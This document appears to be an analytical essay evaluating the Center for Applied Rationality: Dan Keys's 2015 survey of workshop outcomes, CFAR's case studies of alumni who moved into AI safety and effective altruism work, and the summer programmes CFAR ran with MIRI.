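For the second study, Keys surveyed people about a week before their workshop and again about a year later. The study covered the four-day workshops held from February 2014 to April 2015. Of the 196 people who completed the first survey, 135 (69%) answered the second. The gap between the two surveys averaged 361 days and ranged from 190 to 564.

Keys reported each change as an effect size, written *d*:

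*d* = (average after − average before) ÷ standard deviation before

Conscientiousness, the trait of being organised and reliable, rose by 0.24 standard deviations (*d* = 0.24). The standard deviation measures how widely people differ from one another. If scores follow a bell curve, a rise of that size would move someone from the 50th percentile of people about to attend a workshop to about the 59th.

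The table lists all the outcomes. Positive numbers are improvements, and a result counts as significant if one at least that large would occur by chance alone less than 5% of the time.

| Area | Significant improvement | No significant change |
|---|---|---|
| Well-being | Satisfaction with work, school or career 0.36; feeling less stuck 0.31; happiness 0.19; life satisfaction 0.17; satisfaction with romantic life 0.15 | Satisfaction with social life 0.11; social support 0.11 |
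| Personality | Conscientiousness 0.24; general self-efficacy 0.16; emotional stability 0.13; extraversion 0.12 | Agreeableness 0.09; belief that one can change (growth mindset) 0.07; openness to experience 0.01; perfectionism driven by others' expectations −0.07 |
| Behaviour | Finding that emotions help rather than hinder 0.41; rate of acquiring useful techniques 0.34 | Reasoning puzzle 0.19; useful conversations 0.02 |
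| Productivity | Effective approaches to projects 0.45; motivation while working 0.24 | Efficiency at work 0.21; income 0.05; hours worked −0.10 |

Thirteen of the 24 results are significant. If nothing had changed, chance would have produced one or two, so it is not a plausible explanation. Either the participants changed or the study's design made it look as though they had.

Participants reported acquiring a useful technique every 59 days, compared with every 98 days before the workshop. They did not hear about new techniques any more often, but they tried more of them, and 39% of those they tried worked, up from 31%. Kuhn, who attended in May 2013, said a year later that the workshop's advice had helped him set up a system of software tools and regular reviews. He used to forget appointments and lose track of correspondence, but he said this now hardly ever happened.

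### What the survey found about reasoning

The survey tested for four reasoning errors. Three were poor calibration (confidence that does not match accuracy), anchoring (letting an arbitrary number sway an estimate) and framing (answering differently when the same question is presented differently). Keys gave each question to half the participants before the workshop and the other half afterwards, so that nobody could improve through practice. But participants as a whole showed no statistically detectable bias on any of these three measures, so there was no measured bias for the workshop to reduce.

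The fourth was a puzzle. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes, but many people say they cannot tell, because they do not know whether Anne is married. If she is, she is looking at George, who is unmarried. If she isn't, Jack, who is married, is looking at her.

Before the workshop 34% got this right, and afterwards 43% did. With about 60 people in each half, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 8 percentage points to a rise of about 26. Only 14% of people answered correctly in the experiment from which Keys took the puzzle, so CFAR's participants were already unusual when they arrived.

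The workshops may have improved people's reasoning without the survey detecting it. Keys wrote that participants' "epistemics and their impact on the world" were not a focus of the study. In the LessWrong discussion *Is it correct to compare CFAR with religions and mumbo jumbo?*, one reader summed up a sceptic's objection as a demand for evidence that participants make better decisions. Keys's survey does not provide that evidence. Someone can become happier, better organised and more confident while judging arguments about AI as before, and the added confidence may lead her to act faster on what she already believed.

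### How far to trust the improvements

Keys urged particular caution about the two largest effects. CFAR teaches that people should plan for obstacles and that emotions can help them reach their goals, so alumni know which answers are the good ones. Within the measure of effective approaches to projects, planning for obstacles rose most, by 0.48. Murphyjitsu trains this habit, so participants may have acquired it, or they may have learned to value it and rated themselves accordingly. Keys noted that people might also have flattered themselves in the first survey, since they were about to meet the staff who had sent it.

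Ratings from friends would help settle this. Keys sent surveys to two friends of each participant, but he was still collecting their answers when he published. Income and hours worked are harder to exaggerate than motivation, and neither changed, though a year is little time for income to rise.

Drop-out seems to have biased the results less. If the 61 people who never answered the second survey had not changed, each effect would shrink to 69% of its reported size, and the effect on conscientiousness would fall from 0.24 to 0.17. Keys thought this assumption too pessimistic, although some of the missing people might have got worse. He followed up with non-respondents from the last two workshops until 42 of 48 people had replied, and their average improvement was the same as in the whole sample.

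The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. Keys did not use one because he did not want to keep people who were eager to attend away for a year. He argued that people in their twenties do not generally become happier or more emotionally stable, and that their conscientiousness rises by only about 0.03 a year. He also found that participants with a long gap between surveys had improved no more than those with a short one, which is good evidence that the improvement was not steady growth that would have happened anyway.

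It is much weaker evidence against regression to the mean, the tendency of people at an unusually low or high point to return toward their normal level. Suppose our student signs up because her PhD is making her miserable. She may well feel less stuck a year later, with or without CFAR. If she recovers within three months, she will look much the same at six months as at fifteen, and everyone answered the second survey at least 190 days after the first. Keys noted that many participants book months ahead, which gives some of them time to recover before the first survey. He also asked the staff, without telling them why, whether people tended to arrive at a low or a high point. Five replied, with an average rating of 0.4 on a scale from −10 to 10, and all five stressed that they were unsure.

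A poll of five people is too small to rule out the possibility that participants would have improved without the workshop. The intended audience includes people thinking of leaving their careers, and the two largest improvements in well-being were in satisfaction with work and in feeling less stuck, which is where a natural recovery would show.

A LessWrong reader suggested using people who had wanted to attend but had a scheduling conflict as an easier control group. Keys answered that there would be too few of them. CFAR had also considered surveying LessWrong readers or its own newsletter subscribers and decided against both, though even an imperfect comparison would have helped. Another reader urged CFAR to publish its planned analyses in advance. This was a fair request, because CFAR had added or removed eight questions during the study and did not report the answers to them.

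Readers also argued about whether effects of 0.2 to 0.5 should be called "small", as is conventional. One thought that men would pay a great deal for an equivalent gain in height. Another replied that the effects should be compared with what other interventions had achieved. One such comparison is Roberts (2017), a review of 207 studies that tracked personality during interventions such as therapy. The average change was 0.37 over 24 weeks, and it appeared in studies with and without an experimental design, and in interventions for people who were not patients. The University of Illinois' *Counseling, antidepressants change personality for the better, researchers find* (2017) reports that those studies included more than 20,000 people.

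So changes of the size CFAR found are quite believable, and the lack of a control group does not necessarily mean they are spurious. But therapy mostly improved emotional stability, which rose by only 0.13 among CFAR's participants, while their conscientiousness rose more. Many participants probably did become somewhat better organised and more motivated, but by less than the table suggests.

### The argument over a standard metric

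In the LessWrong post *No standard metric for CFAR workshops?*, a reader asked why CFAR did not seem to track a standard outcome for every workshop. The reader said personality surveys are cheap, and asked why CFAR was keeping the results private if it had them. The reader suggested measuring the Big Five personality traits (those in the table, from conscientiousness to openness) or using Raven's Matrices, a test in which people complete visual patterns.

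Keys, who introduced himself as Dan from CFAR, pointed to the 2015 study, which the reader had not known about. He wrote that CFAR was still collecting similar measures but analysed them in large batches, because a single workshop has too few participants to separate a real change from noise. He said CFAR had left these measures out of its 2017 impact report because the report was about alumni's effect on the world, and an average rise in conscientiousness seemed less relevant to this effect.

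Keys thought Raven's Matrices was a poor way to measure the workshops' effect, because a person could become a far better practical problem-solver without scoring any higher. Another reader added that attempts to raise the kind of intelligence the test measures had nearly all failed. The original questioner liked it partly because it measures performance and doesn't rely on self-ratings. Raven's was probably the wrong test, but the concern about self-ratings still applies to the 2015 study, which relied mainly on them and included only a few performance tests, too weak to settle anything.

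CFAR had once built a measure closer to its mission, a metric of "strategic usefulness" that was one of its goals for 2015. It began to track the metric, but then changed direction and stopped trying to raise alumni's scores. One reader remarked that CFAR had set up a way to tell whether it was achieving what it wanted and then thrown it away. Dropping the metric would be sensible if it was a bad measure, but a critic could not easily tell whether CFAR dropped it for that reason or because it was inconvenient.

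At the time of the exchange about metrics, Keys was analysing another couple of years of survey data. CFAR does not seem to have published a comparable before-and-after study since, of those participants or of the workshops it resumed in 2025.

### Better thinking or new acquaintances

Keys acknowledged that his figures combine the effects of techniques learned in class, insights from conversations, new friendships, later volunteering for CFAR, and participants seeing themselves differently just because they had attended a rationality workshop. Counting all of these as effects of the workshop makes sense for someone deciding whether to attend, but it is less useful for working out why alumni went into AI safety.

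Even the rise in conscientiousness could have come from the people participants spent time with. The University of Zurich describes an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned 1,229 undergraduates to study groups of four. Students with more conscientious peers became more conscientious, and the effect was still visible up to three years later. Contact often continued after CFAR workshops too. One participant wrote in *The January 2013 CFAR workshop* that the workshop had a large and lasting benefit, but cautioned that he lived in Berkeley and had many chances to stay connected to CFAR and the rationalist community.

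The survey's own social measures hardly changed, but this explanation could still be right, because the measures covered only how many people participants saw, could confide in or could stay with, not who those people were. If our student drifted away from three friends in her department and grew close to three AI safety researchers, her score would stay the same, even though she would be more likely to hear about a job in AI safety and to take it seriously.

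When CFAR began to study its alumni's careers systematically, it acknowledged that it was hard to pinpoint which parts of their involvement had made a difference (CFAR, 2017). The distinction mattered less to Open Philanthropy, CFAR's main institutional funder, because a workshop could serve its main interest without improving anyone's reasoning. *Center for Applied Rationality General Support* explains that Open Philanthropy was primarily interested in the workshops because they introduced people to the effective altruism community or strengthened their connections with it.

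## How ordinary workshops led people into new careers

*Case Studies Highlighting CFAR's Impact on Existential Risk* (CFAR, January 2017) collects short accounts of what some alumni were doing and how they thought CFAR had influenced them. The accounts help separate influences that the survey combined. Some alumni had applied a technique to a career decision they were stuck on. Others had met people doing the kind of work that they themselves had only donated to. In Boston, alumni strengthened a local community that helped start the Future of Life Institute.

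CFAR chose the cases itself, looking for alumni whose work was relevant to existential risk, especially AI safety. It recorded guesses, mostly from the alumni themselves, about what would have happened without CFAR. The collection leaves out anyone who went home and carried on as before, so it can show how a workshop might change a career but not how often that happened. CFAR also had a practical reason to publish the cases, since Open Philanthropy had said it would consider evidence of alumni's changed plans when deciding whether to renew its grant.

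A user called Unnamed (2017) posted a link to the case studies on LessWrong on January 10. It drew one comment, from a reader who was "updating very slightly" toward thinking that CFAR had a large impact. A small update seems reasonable, since the case studies were chosen successes.

CFAR profiled thirteen people individually. Three had attended the MIRI Summer Fellows Program, a three-week training for prospective AI safety researchers. The other ten had attended a mainline workshop or one of the early camps, and four of those ten were doing technical AI safety research by 2017.

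### Getting past an obstacle

Benya Fallenstein had worked with MIRI on research while she was at the University of Vienna, and MIRI had talked about hiring her full time. She was very hesitant, for reasons she found hard to explain. She attended a workshop in July 2013, and soon afterwards talked the decision through with a CFAR staff member. Using goal factoring and other techniques, she worked out why leaving her PhD felt so bad. She realised she could fix the drawbacks, and planned a move to MIRI that she felt able to make.

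This is close to what our imaginary student did with her table, except that Fallenstein already had an employer waiting. The workshop helped her do something she already half wanted to do. It was not what got her interested in AI risk or introduced her to MIRI. The staff member was not an entirely neutral adviser, since CFAR still shared an office with MIRI. CFAR does not estimate what she would have done without the conversation. Perhaps a patient friend could have helped her as much, but she had been stuck until then.

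Fallenstein was MIRI's first major research hire after it chose to concentrate on technical work, and she came to lead its research on "agent foundations", the mathematical theory of how an ideal reasoner should think and act. Nate Soares, who became MIRI's executive director in May 2015, credited her with much of the success of that change. He also said that MIRI brought him on in 2014 because she had asked after him following a research workshop, and he thought he would otherwise have taken at least a couple of years longer to get involved. CFAR deserves some credit for Soares's career too, but only to the extent that Fallenstein would not have joined MIRI without it.

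Jessica Taylor's case is a clearer example of someone choosing between two jobs. She was part of the Bay Area rationalist community and expected to do machine learning research at Google, where she hoped to have some influence on AI safety. At her workshop in January 2015, she focused on her career. She used goal factoring, talked to other participants and staff, and decided to work at MIRI. She joined in August and became the lead researcher on its machine learning agenda, which Soares guessed would probably not exist without her.

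Taylor thought she would more likely than not have joined MIRI eventually, but later than she did. She put the chance that she would never have joined at 10% to 50%.

Patrick LaVictoire attended a workshop in 2012, when he was struggling to choose between an academic career and data science. Goal factoring helped him decide, as did Internal Family Systems, a form of psychotherapy that treats a person's conflicting motives as separate parts. He chose to leave academia for Silicon Valley, so the techniques did not lead him directly to AI safety. The workshop also strengthened his existing connections with people around MIRI. He later attended MIRI's own workshops, co-wrote a paper, and joined the organization in 2015.

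Looking back, he guessed that CFAR had raised his chance of working at MIRI from about 30% to about 60%. Imagine 100 people in his position. Without CFAR, 30 of them join MIRI, and with CFAR, 60 do. Thirty of those 60 would have joined anyway, so the chance that CFAR made the difference for any one of them is:

(60% − 30%) ÷ 60% = 50%

By his own numbers, CFAR deserves half the credit for his joining MIRI. This assumes that CFAR never discouraged anyone who would otherwise have joined. If it had discouraged some of those first 30 people, more than half of the eventual 60 would owe their jobs to it.

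CFAR's share of the credit for LaVictoire depends heavily on his chance of joining without CFAR, which is the harder of the two numbers to know. If that chance had been 45%, CFAR's share would fall to 25%. LaVictoire said he did not expect to be especially well calibrated on such questions, and it is hard for people to remember how unlikely a job looked before they had it. Taylor directly estimated the chance that she would not have joined without CFAR, so CFAR's share of the credit in her case is 10% to 50%, plus some for getting her there sooner.

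Shares worked out like this do not have to add up to 100%. LaVictoire might not have joined without MIRI's own workshops either, so by the same reasoning MIRI could claim half the credit or more. If every organisation that helped him counted its share, the shares could add up to more than one career.

Soares thought that a lack of talented people had held back MIRI's research team from 2013 to 2016, and that if one of its researchers had not joined, MIRI would most likely have had a smaller team rather than hired someone else. This makes each hire more valuable than it would be at an organisation with many good applicants. The gain from Taylor joining MIRI is still smaller than the full value of her work there, since she might have done something useful for AI safety at Google.

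Most of MIRI's staff had attended a CFAR workshop, including some who needed no help deciding to work there. Soares estimated that the resulting improvements in personal effectiveness accounted for 5–10% of MIRI's research output, and cited double crux as one technique that helped researchers work together. MIRI had six research fellows at the time, so this is very roughly 30–60% of one fellow's work. Taylor thought CFAR had made her 15–20% more productive. When she was stuck on a research question, she used Focusing to ask herself why she thought the thing was possible, and often started making progress again. These are rough estimates from people who liked CFAR, but if they are even roughly right, the workshops also helped AI safety by making existing researchers better at their jobs.

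### Meeting people who already did the work

Fallenstein, Taylor and LaVictoire all had some connection with MIRI or the people around it before they attended. The workshop brought several other alumni into contact with people who worked on existential risk themselves. Effective altruists call this "direct work", as opposed to "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the income.

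Three of them ended up at Arbital, a small startup building an online platform for discussing complicated subjects such as existential risk. Yudkowsky had the idea in 2014, and Alexei Andreev took it on the following year. By the spring of 2016 Arbital had a team of four, all CFAR alumni. Andreev said the project needed people who had strong technical skills and closely shared its values, and that such people were hard to find.

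Eric Rogstad, who attended a workshop in June 2014, met Andreev at that year's alumni reunion. Working directly on existential risk had seemed to him only "one of those things that it might be good to do", but meeting people who did it made it a real option. He also remembered conversations, including some at an alumni workshop, in which he tried to work out why he did not feel fully convinced by his own explicit view of the likely future. By late 2015 he was looking for direct work, and he joined Andreev as a co-founder.

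CFAR had a technique, called Internal Double Crux, for the kind of doubt Rogstad described. A person treats two conflicting parts of themselves as the two sides of an argument and looks for what would change each side's mind. In a year-end letter to alumni, CFAR (2017) wrote that "a surprising amount of CFAR's impact" had come from helping participants use the technique to think about existential risk. The staff planned to spend four days the following January practising it on one another.

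The letter does not name the programmes, but the admission is striking from an organisation whose introductory timetable hardly mentioned AI. Some participants were evidently examining their feelings about human extinction with a staff member's help. This could help someone who believes the arguments but cannot act on them. But a helper already convinced that the danger is urgent may struggle to give doubts a fair hearing.

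Stephanie Zolayvar was earning to give as a software engineer at Google in Seattle. She donated mostly to global poverty charities, with some going to existential risk. She attended a workshop in September 2014, then a training for mentors, and then volunteered at several more workshops. As she got to know people in direct work, she started to think of herself as someone who could do it too. In mid-2015 she left Google and moved to the Bay Area, where she would be near her new friends. She estimated that a third of her progress toward being able to do important work came from CFAR's programmes and the rest from other things in the local rationalist and effective altruist community.

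Peter McIntyre, an Australian medical student already very interested in effective altruism, found a job indirectly through contacts he made at a workshop. He attended it in January 2015 and interned at CFAR for a month. Some other participants helped organise Effective Altruism Global, and through them he came to run its Melbourne event that year. Conversations at the event persuaded him to take time off from medicine immediately. People he met through the conference led him to three job offers, including one from 80,000 Hours, where he became director of coaching.

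CFAR's collection includes guesses from these alumni and from Stefan Schubert about what would have happened otherwise. Schubert was a postdoctoral researcher at the London School of Economics who had come across the online rationalist community in late 2013. At a workshop in June 2014, he met people who were very motivated to do good, and he came away feeling that important work was more urgent.

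| Alumnus | First workshop or camp | Where they worked by 2017 | What might have happened without CFAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexei Andreev | 2011 | Arbital | The same steps, but perhaps later, and with some chance of missing each one |
| Eric Rogstad | June 2014 | Arbital | A typical software job, with 10% of his income going to GiveWell's recommended charities and MIRI |
| Stephanie Zolayvar | September 2014 | Arbital | Still in Seattle doing something similar, unless another event had changed her plans |
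| Peter McIntyre | January 2015 | 80,000 Hours | More likely than not, finishing medical school, then perhaps an effective altruist job two years later |
| Stefan Schubert | June 2014 | Centre for Effective Altruism | Much the same path one or two years later, or a more traditional academic job |

Several of these people thought they might have reached roughly the same place a little later without the workshop. If a workshop speeds someone up by two years, that is only 5% of a forty-year career, so it deserves much less credit than one that leads them to a different career. Those two years might still be worth more than average if the person joins a small field early or if there is little time to solve the problem, and people worried about AI risk tend to believe both are true.

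Rogstad and Zolayvar describe larger changes. Both thought they would otherwise probably have stayed in ordinary jobs and kept donating. But a donor who moves into direct work usually gives up a good salary, and charities lose the donations. Most of Zolayvar's donations had been going to people in poverty. Whether the change was an improvement depends on what Arbital achieved, and in January 2017 CFAR could say only that it might substantially affect public discussion.

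The connection with AI safety is also looser in this group. McIntyre advised people on their careers, including some who wanted to work on AI safety, and Schubert studied which causes deserved priority. Neither was an AI safety researcher, but CFAR included both because it considered broader work in effective altruism relevant to existential risk, which is a defensible view.

Ben Hoffman's case most closely matches what CFAR said its classes were for. He attended the 2011 minicamp and several later programmes, and he thought CFAR and the rationalist community had changed how he formed beliefs. He became more willing to build his own picture of a subject without relying on outside standards. He also began to seek out friends who were good sources of information and arguments, which exposed him to a wider range of views. He thought he would otherwise have been earning to give, perhaps in finance.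 Instead, he moved to the Bay Area, worked at GiveWell, and then spent several months independently researching the risks of AI.

This case has the most to do with better reasoning, but Hoffman gave CFAR direct credit for only about 20% of these changes. He credited the rationalist community with another 40%, and thought CFAR had contributed indirectly to that part.

### Boston and the Future of Life Institute

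CFAR's most impressive example is the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which does research and outreach on existential risks, particularly those from advanced AI. CFAR lists four of FLI's five founders as alumni: the cosmologist Max Tegmark, Meia Chita-Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Victoria Krakovna. The fifth, Anthony Aguirre, had not been to a workshop.

CFAR's explanation of how the workshops contributed has several steps:

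1. Krakovna attended the 2011 minicamp and met some Boston rationalists there. That autumn she moved to Boston for her PhD and joined their community.
2. The community had held monthly LessWrong meetups since 2010. It became much more active between 2011 and 2013, after many members attended CFAR workshops and got to know rationalists in the Bay Area.
3. In 2013 Krakovna and several others set up a group house called Citadel.
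4. Tegmark, Chita-Tegmark and Tallinn attended the March 2013 workshop. They got to know the Boston community that autumn, when Tegmark and Tallinn visited Citadel and met Krakovna.
5. The founders launched FLI in March 2014. Krakovna coordinated the volunteers, and Citadel became a centre for their work.
6. In January 2015 FLI held a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico.

The conference brought leading AI researchers from universities and companies together with people working on safety. Afterward, Elon Musk gave $10 million for AI safety research, Open Philanthropy added $1.2 million, and more than 8,000 people signed an open letter on research priorities. Soares, whom Fallenstein had helped bring to MIRI, was heavily involved in MIRI's preparations for the conference. Krakovna met the leaders of DeepMind there, which eventually led to a job on its AI safety team.

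Krakovna is also the strongest individual case because, of the four technical researchers among the ten alumni, she is the only one who had not given AI safety much thought before her first workshop. In an early comment on LessWrong, she wrote that she cared much less about friendly AI than about building rationality skills. However, she had applied to a camp with existential risk in its title, so she was not typical of the general public.

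In her 2013 account, she wrote that she tried many of the techniques after the camp but slipped back into her old habits. She had regular Skype calls with other campers for about a year, which she found encouraging but too infrequent to make much difference. The memory of a group of clever people working on real problems together stayed with her and inspired her to go to local meetups. According to CFAR, conversations with friends in the Boston community then gradually led her to take AI risk more seriously.

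She thought the people she had met through CFAR had made her more likely to become deeply involved in that community, and that the community had made her more likely to work on AI safety. She also thought CFAR's habits of strategic thinking had helped her switch to a more suitable project and adviser in the fourth year of her PhD, and that the switch had let her finish at least a year earlier. DeepMind would not have given her a research job without the doctorate.

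CFAR's role in creating Citadel is less certain. Jim Babcock, a Boston alumnus who lived there, guessed that without CFAR nobody would have formed the house in 2013, and that the community would have been much less able to support FLI. But Krakovna said she was also inspired by a visit to a rationalist house in New York, which left her "ridiculously envious" of people who saw one another every day. At a later meetup in Boston she suggested starting one locally, and the group found a seven-bedroom apartment in nearby Somerville. The New York house might have inspired someone in Boston even if CFAR had never existed, though perhaps not Krakovna, who had started going to meetups because of the minicamp.

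After moving in, the residents spent evenings on goal factoring and habit training. They rewarded one another with shiny gems for helping with tasks or trying something new. More usefully for FLI, visiting rationalists stayed in the guest room. Krakovna admitted at the time that she was overexcited about the house and did not yet know how it would affect their lives.

The weakest link is between the Boston community and the decision to found FLI, because at least one founder was already committed to the cause. The American Institute of Physics records that Tallinn had started the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge with Martin Rees and Huw Price in 2012, the year before his CFAR workshop. When FLI launched, the Cambridge centre's news item described him as one of its founders and one of FLI's five founding members. CFAR did not introduce him to Tegmark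 and Aguirre, since the three had worked together on a conference in 2011. By 2013 they and Chita-Tegmark already wanted to do more about existential risk.

So having four alumni among the five founders is weaker evidence of CFAR's influence than it seems. Tallinn attended a CFAR workshop, but he was the sort of person who started existential-risk organisations anyway. According to CFAR, the founders gained from Boston a clearer idea of the organisation they wanted, in which idealistic volunteers would contribute many of the ideas and do much of the work. They also gained some of the volunteers, although others came from universities and effective altruism groups.

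Tegmark told CFAR that it "was instrumental in the birth of the Future of Life Institute", because seeing so many talented and idealistic people gave him confidence that the founders could succeed. Open Philanthropy also believed the workshops had played a significant role, but it based this partly on Tegmark's comments and partly on conversations with CFAR, so its view adds little independent evidence.

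Tegmark's account of the founding, in the epilogue to his book *Life 3.0*, fits part of CFAR's explanation. *Life 3.0 Epilogue Summary & Analysis*, SuperSummary's study guide to the book, names Tegmark, his wife and Krakovna as founders and mentions a visit to the Science Museum in London that moved him deeply. Krakovna's prominence supports the route through Boston, while the museum visit shows that Tegmark also had reasons that didn't come from anyone at CFAR.

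Krakovna's guess is probably the fairest. She thought that without inspiration and support from the rationalist community, FLI would probably not have existed in the form it took, and the conference might not have happened in January 2015. Some of the founders would most likely have started another project to reduce existential risk. Crediting CFAR also requires accepting Babcock's guess about Citadel. If the two guesses were independent and each had a 70% chance of being right, there would be only a 49% chance that both were right. CFAR's largest success may therefore have been to help a determined group start sooner and with more volunteers, which could still be worth more than any of the individual careers.

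### Shared recruits with effective altruism

Many of these alumni were already effective altruists, or close to it, before they attended, and CFAR had sought such people out. By the end of 2013 it treated an applicant's wish to do good as a major criterion for financial aid. It had given scholarships to people from MIRI, the Centre for Effective Altruism, Giving What We Can (whose members pledge a tenth of their income to charity) and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It also helped students who had no official connection to the movement but wanted to spend their careers improving the world. In 2016 Open Philanthropy's grant included $100,000 for workshop scholarships, enough to pay the full $3,900 fee for about 25 people.

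CFAR also taught at effective altruism events. In the summer of 2013, it ran a free, shortened workshop for about 50 people at the Effective Altruism Summit. Holly Morgan, a former director of the charity The Life You Can Save, kept a diary of the event. According to The Life You Can Save's *Effective Altruism Summit*, the rationality training took three days, and everyone attended 11 sessions. Morgan met many people there who had become interested in effective altruism through LessWrong, and she recommended a CFAR course to newcomers as an easier introduction than the website.

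The participants adapted the exercises to their cause. In one class, they spent about ten minutes rehearsing a trigger and the action it should prompt. Morgan's example was to walk past street fundraisers and imagine each clipboard as a wad of donations that would catch fire unless she stopped to talk about effective charities. In another class, the group went to a shopping mall to do things outside their comfort zones. Morgan had thought of asking strangers to take a giving pledge but never did, and she lost $80 to salespeople. The participants were already altruistic, and CFAR was teaching them to act on their altruism.

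Two years later CFAR sold workshops to the same audience at a discount. EA Newsletter (2015), which went to 5,656 subscribers that October, advertised CFAR's largest workshop so far, to be held in San Francisco in mid-November. Anyone who had attended an Effective Altruism Global conference that year could pay $2,900 instead of $3,900. Full-time students and people working at nonprofits paid half price, $1,950, and CFAR offered further aid case by case.

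Some people also went from workshops to effective altruism conferences. Schubert guessed that he would not have gone to Effective Altruism Global in 2014 if he had not been to a workshop that June, and he thought the two events together had drawn him into the movement much faster. McIntyre was already interested in effective altruism when he met conference organisers at CFAR, and he became an organiser himself. An effective altruism group, a conference and a workshop could all have influenced the same person. Without CFAR, some of these people would have met through the groups or conferences. Zolayvar acknowledged that Effective Altruism Global might have changed her plans instead.

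Local organisers also brought CFAR to their cities. CFAR thanked eight effective altruists by name for helping with its two Prague workshops in late 2017, and said both had gone excellently despite the distance from Berkeley. In Boston, CFAR's workshops had helped an existing community become more active and better coordinated. Prague already had a group that could run two residential workshops, and that group helped CFAR recruit new participants.

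## Programmes designed to recruit for AI safety

From 2015 CFAR also ran programmes for people it hoped would work on AI safety. Attendance was free, and staff chose participants for their technical ability and interest in the subject. Several later took jobs at MIRI or organisations close to it. But many had read about AI safety, or even done research on it, before they applied, so often they only needed help committing to it.

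### The MIRI Summer Fellows Program

The first MIRI Summer Fellows Program (MSFP) lasted three weeks, from July 7 to 26, 2015. MIRI paid for it and CFAR ran it. Salamon had announced it only ten weeks earlier, according to the *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*. The organisers admitted it was a last-minute idea, and at first they would commit to it only if they found at least 14 good participants. They set no formal prerequisites, but they wanted people with mathematical ability who could learn to do technical research on alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals match what people want.

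The organisers said they could not have planned such a programme a year before. AI risk had become more respectable, and mathematicians who would once have been hard to interest were now applying. Working for MIRI was also less of a threat to CFAR's broad appeal than in 2014. CFAR had evidently worried that an open association with AI risk would put other people off.

MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* (2016) says that the 2015 programme helped MIRI find one full-time and two part-time researchers. Three is a small number, but MIRI's whole research team was small.

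The full-time researcher was almost certainly Scott Garrabrant, one of the three MSFP participants in CFAR's case studies. He was a graduate student in mathematics at the University of California, Los Angeles, and had already made progress on some of MIRI's research problems. With a year of his PhD left, he was deciding between MIRI and a postdoc in combinatorics. At MSFP he met people who got him excited about MIRI and encouraged him to graduate at an odd time of year. He finished his PhD in five months and joined MIRI in December 2015.

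He later did most of MIRI's work on logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Soares considered it MIRI's most important research result of the previous five years.

Garrabrant guessed that without the programme he would most likely have joined MIRI half a year later, though he might have taken the postdoc. The shorter delay fits the dates, since he would otherwise have graduated around the summer of 2016. But the less likely outcome could matter more. Suppose he had an 80% chance of joining six months late and a 20% chance of never joining, and that he would stay for ten years. The programme's expected gain for MIRI is then:

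(0.8 × 0.5 years) + (0.2 × 10 years) = 2.4 years of his work

The percentages are only an illustration. With these numbers, five-sixths of the gain comes from the outcome he thought less likely, but he did not say how likely it was.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen was a graduate student in logic at Berkeley and already interested in AI safety. He had assumed he would need several more years of education before he could contribute. At MSFP he realised he did not need to wait for permission. He became a research associate at MIRI, where he assisted Garrabrant and helped prepare papers. He also credited CFAR with making him better at research, especially at thinking about the big picture.

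Benson-Tilsen did not guess what would have happened otherwise. His earlier assumption suggests that he might have started several years later, but this is probably an upper limit, because he was studying in the same city as MIRI and someone else might well have told him sooner that he was ready.

Eric Bruylant had read a lot about AI safety and had ambitious ideas for improving the world, but had made little progress on them. He described the attitude of people at CFAR as "the exact opposite of learned helplessness". During the programme he learned to discuss his ideas in a way that got other people to act on them, provided the ideas survived their criticism. In the Bay Area he heard about Arbital from Alexei Andreev, and he joined in early 2016 to build its user community. He thought he probably would not have changed in these ways without CFAR.

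Bruylant therefore gives the programme the most credit, although his job at Arbital was further from AI safety research than the other two men's jobs. All three already believed that AI safety mattered, and MSFP gave them confidence, contacts and a reason to act that summer.

### Later summer programmes

The 2016 programme ran for 16 days in June and had 14 participants, including undergraduates, startup founders and assistant professors. They began with a four-day CFAR retreat. After a day's rest they took a two-day course on MIRI's research agenda, then spent three days working on research problems together. The last three days included forecasting practice, individual meetings with MIRI's researchers and planning for future collaborations.

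MIRI said the programmes' main purpose was to teach, although they had also proved useful for identifying people to hire. MIRI's staff would know far more about a participant after living and working with them for two weeks than after an interview.

In 2017 MIRI did not need CFAR to run the programme, but CFAR chose to run one anyway in September, called the AI Summer Fellows Program (AISFP). The *CFAR 2017 Retrospective* says that staff wanted to keep improving at helping people tackle AI risk, and that working with mathematicians and programmers often gave them promising ideas. In the discussion below it, Salamon argued that the good CFAR did was almost proportional to the number of free programmes it could run, because it could aim them at people likely to matter for AI. That number depended on donations.

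MIRI was a partner again in 2018. *AI Summer Fellows Program* (colm, 2018) advertised a free course from June 27 to July 14 for about 20 to 24 people, and MIRI staff interviewed the finalists. The course covered CFAR's techniques, careful reasoning about philosophically confusing questions, and AI forecasting, with Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* as an example of the material. Participants also practised research with MIRI staff and took crash courses in subjects such as decision theory.

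Daniel Filan of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at Berkeley, was one of those who attended. According to CHAI (2018), he discussed alignment problems there with MIRI's researchers and people early in their careers. Participants could therefore also make useful contacts outside MIRI.

For the fifth programme, from August 9 to 24, 2019, the organisers went back to the name MSFP. MIRI (2019) offered free food and lodging at CFAR's venue in Bodega Bay, on the coast north of San Francisco. Applicants had one or two Skype interviews and had to be free of pressing deadlines so they could concentrate. MIRI promised to cover the main disagreements among leading figures in the field and the arguments for different views. It also wanted participants to ask themselves why they believed what they did about the future of AI.

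This is a fairer way to introduce AI risk than leaving it to dinner conversations with whoever is there. But MIRI also promised a grounding in "the MIRI perspective on AI safety", and its researchers led the practical work. A participant might finish the two weeks knowing other views existed but having worked only on problems MIRI considered important.

### The machine learning and strategy workshops

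In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) recommended a grant of $111,757 to CFAR. The grant almost certainly did not pay for that month's MSFP, a possibility Issa Rice raised in the *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*. MIRI funded MSFP, which had ended more than a month before FLI paid the grant on September 1.

Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Anna Salamon*, says the Future of Life Institute (FLI) grant was for a 2016 workshop for 45 of the most promising AI students, from undergraduates to postdocs, with continued contact afterwards. FLI's *$11M AI safety research program launched* lists a separate award for SPARC, CFAR's summer programme for school students, so this grant did not fund SPARC. In the comments on Arthur's *AIRCS workshop how I failed to be recruited at MIRI*, a CFAR organiser later identified the workshop as "CFAR for ML" (machine learning), a one-off experiment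 held in September 2016 and funded by an FLI grant.

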